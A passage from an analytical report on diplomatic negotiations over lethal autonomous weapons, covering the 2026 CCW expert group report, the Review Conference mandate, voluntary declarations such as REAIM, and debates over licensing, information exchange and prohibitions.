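Delegates removed two other provisions late in the talks. Ireland and France regretted that the report no longer called for legal reviews of modified weapons. Norway and France regretted the removal of a rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters without a person's approval. Turkey was still commenting on what seems to be this rule on the afternoon of 4 September, so delegates probably removed it in the final hours.

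These cuts affect most of what a licensing authority would need, including traceability (records of how a weapon reached its decision). States could still build a licensing system without this material in the report, but they would have to start almost from nothing.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute but did not name the states. The public record does not show who demanded each cut, because the Chair moved the most contested paragraphs to an informal meeting.

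On 3 September the American delegate asked the Group to distinguish carefully between statements of existing law and other recommendations, since states have joined different treaties. After the adoption, the United States listed reviews of modified weapons among the topics that needed more time. The Pentagon's own directive already requires such reviews, so if American diplomats opposed the paragraph, they were probably objecting to an international rule and not to the practice.

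### Turkey's understanding

Turkey put the most explicit limits on record before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Turkey also understood each "must" in the text to reflect only a state's existing duties. In its view, references to human control do not require a person to control the weapon directly at every moment. It added that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

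Turkey's reading does not change the text for other states. But no delegate has pointed to a sentence in the report that requires such sharing, so Turkey was mainly guarding against a future argument that the report does require it.

The reservation would also obstruct some measures much more than others. It would rule out an inspection in which foreign engineers read a drone's targeting program, but not the sample declaration for the drone battalion, which withheld the code. It would also allow a message that a boat is out of control, since that contains no proprietary technology. Turkey's concern about secrets is therefore a good reason to refuse some forms of verification, but a poor one to refuse declarations and notifications altogether.

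### How many states wanted a treaty

Supporters of a treaty went to the Review Conference with more backing than ever. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft. A year later it spoke for 47, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, the count had risen to 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority.

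In 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution had also called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Russia and the United States voted against it. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Some of the 163 states that voted for the resolution may not want a treaty now, since a government can support a non-binding resolution and still prefer more discussion in Geneva. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is probably the better measure of support for a treaty, although being open to negotiating one is also a modest commitment. Neither total would be enough to agree a treaty in the CCW,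 where decisions need consensus.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a treaty. In October they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW, by the end of that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower schedule. Under it, states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028.

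The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

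States accepted the two years Schialer proposed but did not agree that the result would be a protocol. The Group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate", so "elaborate" replaced it. Jurist explains that states will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished. This postpones the main dispute. A state that wants no treaty can take part for two years and still refuse one at the end, though refusing may be harder once a detailed text exists.

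The states that mattered most were cautious for different reasons. Russia maintains that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. In September its delegate wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, but it wanted the work to continue, and in September it had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting days, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Israel opposed binding rules too.

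China's position was less clear. Its delegate welcomed the Group's report in September, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. That left China free to accept almost any outcome, and other states could not tell from the statement which rules it would accept for its own weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued in September that the Group's old mandate was over. After the conference, it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, considered the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Both judgements are fair, since the Group now has to produce an instrument rather than just elements of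 one, but no state has to be bound by it.

Some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to leave the CCW and start a separate process, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A separate group could adopt strong rules quickly, including declarations and notifications, because no single state could block them. But it would probably do so without Russia or the United States. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Information exchange in particular would achieve little among states such as Austria and New Zealand, which have little reason to fear each other's drones.

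### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

States have made voluntary commitments alongside the talks in Geneva. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration covers military AI in general, including autonomous weapons. Under it, endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence uses. Militaries should test their systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had reissued a month before the declaration's launch.

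Its transparency provisions mainly serve a military's own defence staff, who should be able to see and audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This would help an engineer investigate why a drone attacked a combine harvester. Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate information" to everyone else about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. A government could therefore meet this commitment by publishing its test procedures or by issuing only a press release.

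The Netherlands and South Korea started a second series of commitments with the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a more specific document with 20 principles. It encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. For example, a ministry might tell a neighbouring state who approves its autonomous weapons and what tests they must pass. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the document, and the United States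 and China did not.

Strained relations between the United States and its allies probably discouraged some governments from giving their support. Even so, support fell when the principles became more concrete, although they were still voluntary. The United States' refusal to endorse them also weakens the political declaration, because a rival has less reason to rely on the declaration's promises if the government that wrote it will not endorse a broadly similar document three years later.

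The voluntary agreements on autonomous weapons contain useful descriptions of good practice, but they haven't created a regular exchange of information like the yearly one under the Vienna Document. They set no date or format for reports and don't provide for anyone to check them. They also don't require a state to notify a neighbour when a weapon malfunctions.

### Why some states prefer voluntary exchange

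Unlike an international licence, voluntary exchange gives outsiders no say in which weapons a state may have. A government that describes its legal reviews at a meeting in Geneva chooses what to reveal and can stop at any time. India's delegate wanted the Group to become a place where states compare how they apply the agreed elements and exchange best practices, but warned that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research.

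The United States argued, partly on practical grounds, that technology and military practice change quickly, so diplomats drafting an instrument need to hear what armies are doing. It proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their duties under humanitarian law, and called them a confidence-building and transparency measure with benefits of their own. This is a reasonable place to start, because officials who have compared their procedures for several years may find it easier to agree on a common form for declarations.

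*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) attributes the divisions in the Group to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries. A government whose companies export drones has much more reason to resist a licensing test that some of those drones would fail than to resist a seminar on legal reviews.

But the information the United States offered to exchange would do little to prevent states from misreading one another. It would show how lawyers review a weapon, not how many drones are in a depot, whether their autonomous mode is on in peacetime, or whether one has just stopped responding to its operator. States would also learn little when another state withheld information, because a voluntary exchange would not commit it to share any. Belarus, by contrast, broke a commitment when it withheld its figures in February 2022.

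### Why treaty supporters want prohibitions first

Many supporters of a treaty object to licensing for a different reason. They want states to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and licensing would serve only the second aim. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A farmhouse with soldiers inside can become a lawful target, but it is not military by nature, so only a weapon under human control could attack it.

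The imagined drone would probably satisfy both rules, because it attacks self-propelled guns and not the people on foot around them. A drone that targets individual soldiers would not, however accurate it was. If states set up a licensing authority before agreeing on this ban, someone could apply to license such a drone, and supporters of the ban would refuse the licence whatever the drone's error rate. Austria's delegate wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A licensing authority would need that distinction before it could write its standards.

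If states license autonomous weapons before banning them, a ban will be more expensive because armies will already have bought the weapons and factories will depend on the sales. Voluntary measures may also make a ban harder to achieve if states that oppose a treaty can cite them as proof that they have already acted. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Opponents of a ban can answer that a treaty rejected by the main military powers will protect few civilians, while licences and better tests might protect some now.

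This objection is much stronger against licensing than against information exchange, because a licence approves a weapon and a report that a boat has fired without orders does not. The American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and warnings in 1972 without accepting each other's reasons for being at sea. States could likewise notify one another about malfunctions while disagreeing about whether the weapons should exist.

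Some supporters of a treaty already accept a mixture of legally binding rules and other measures. Norway wants the negotiations to aim for binding rules and leave room for practical measures and guidelines. Switzerland would combine legally binding elements with politically binding ones. The United States could accept some of the same practical measures as Norway, but it would prefer them to new prohibitions, while Norway wants both. When the Group meets in 2027, a delegation could propose a common form for reporting malfunctions without first resolving that dispute. None of the 26 states that spoke in the preparatory committee's debate in September 2026 proposed such a form.
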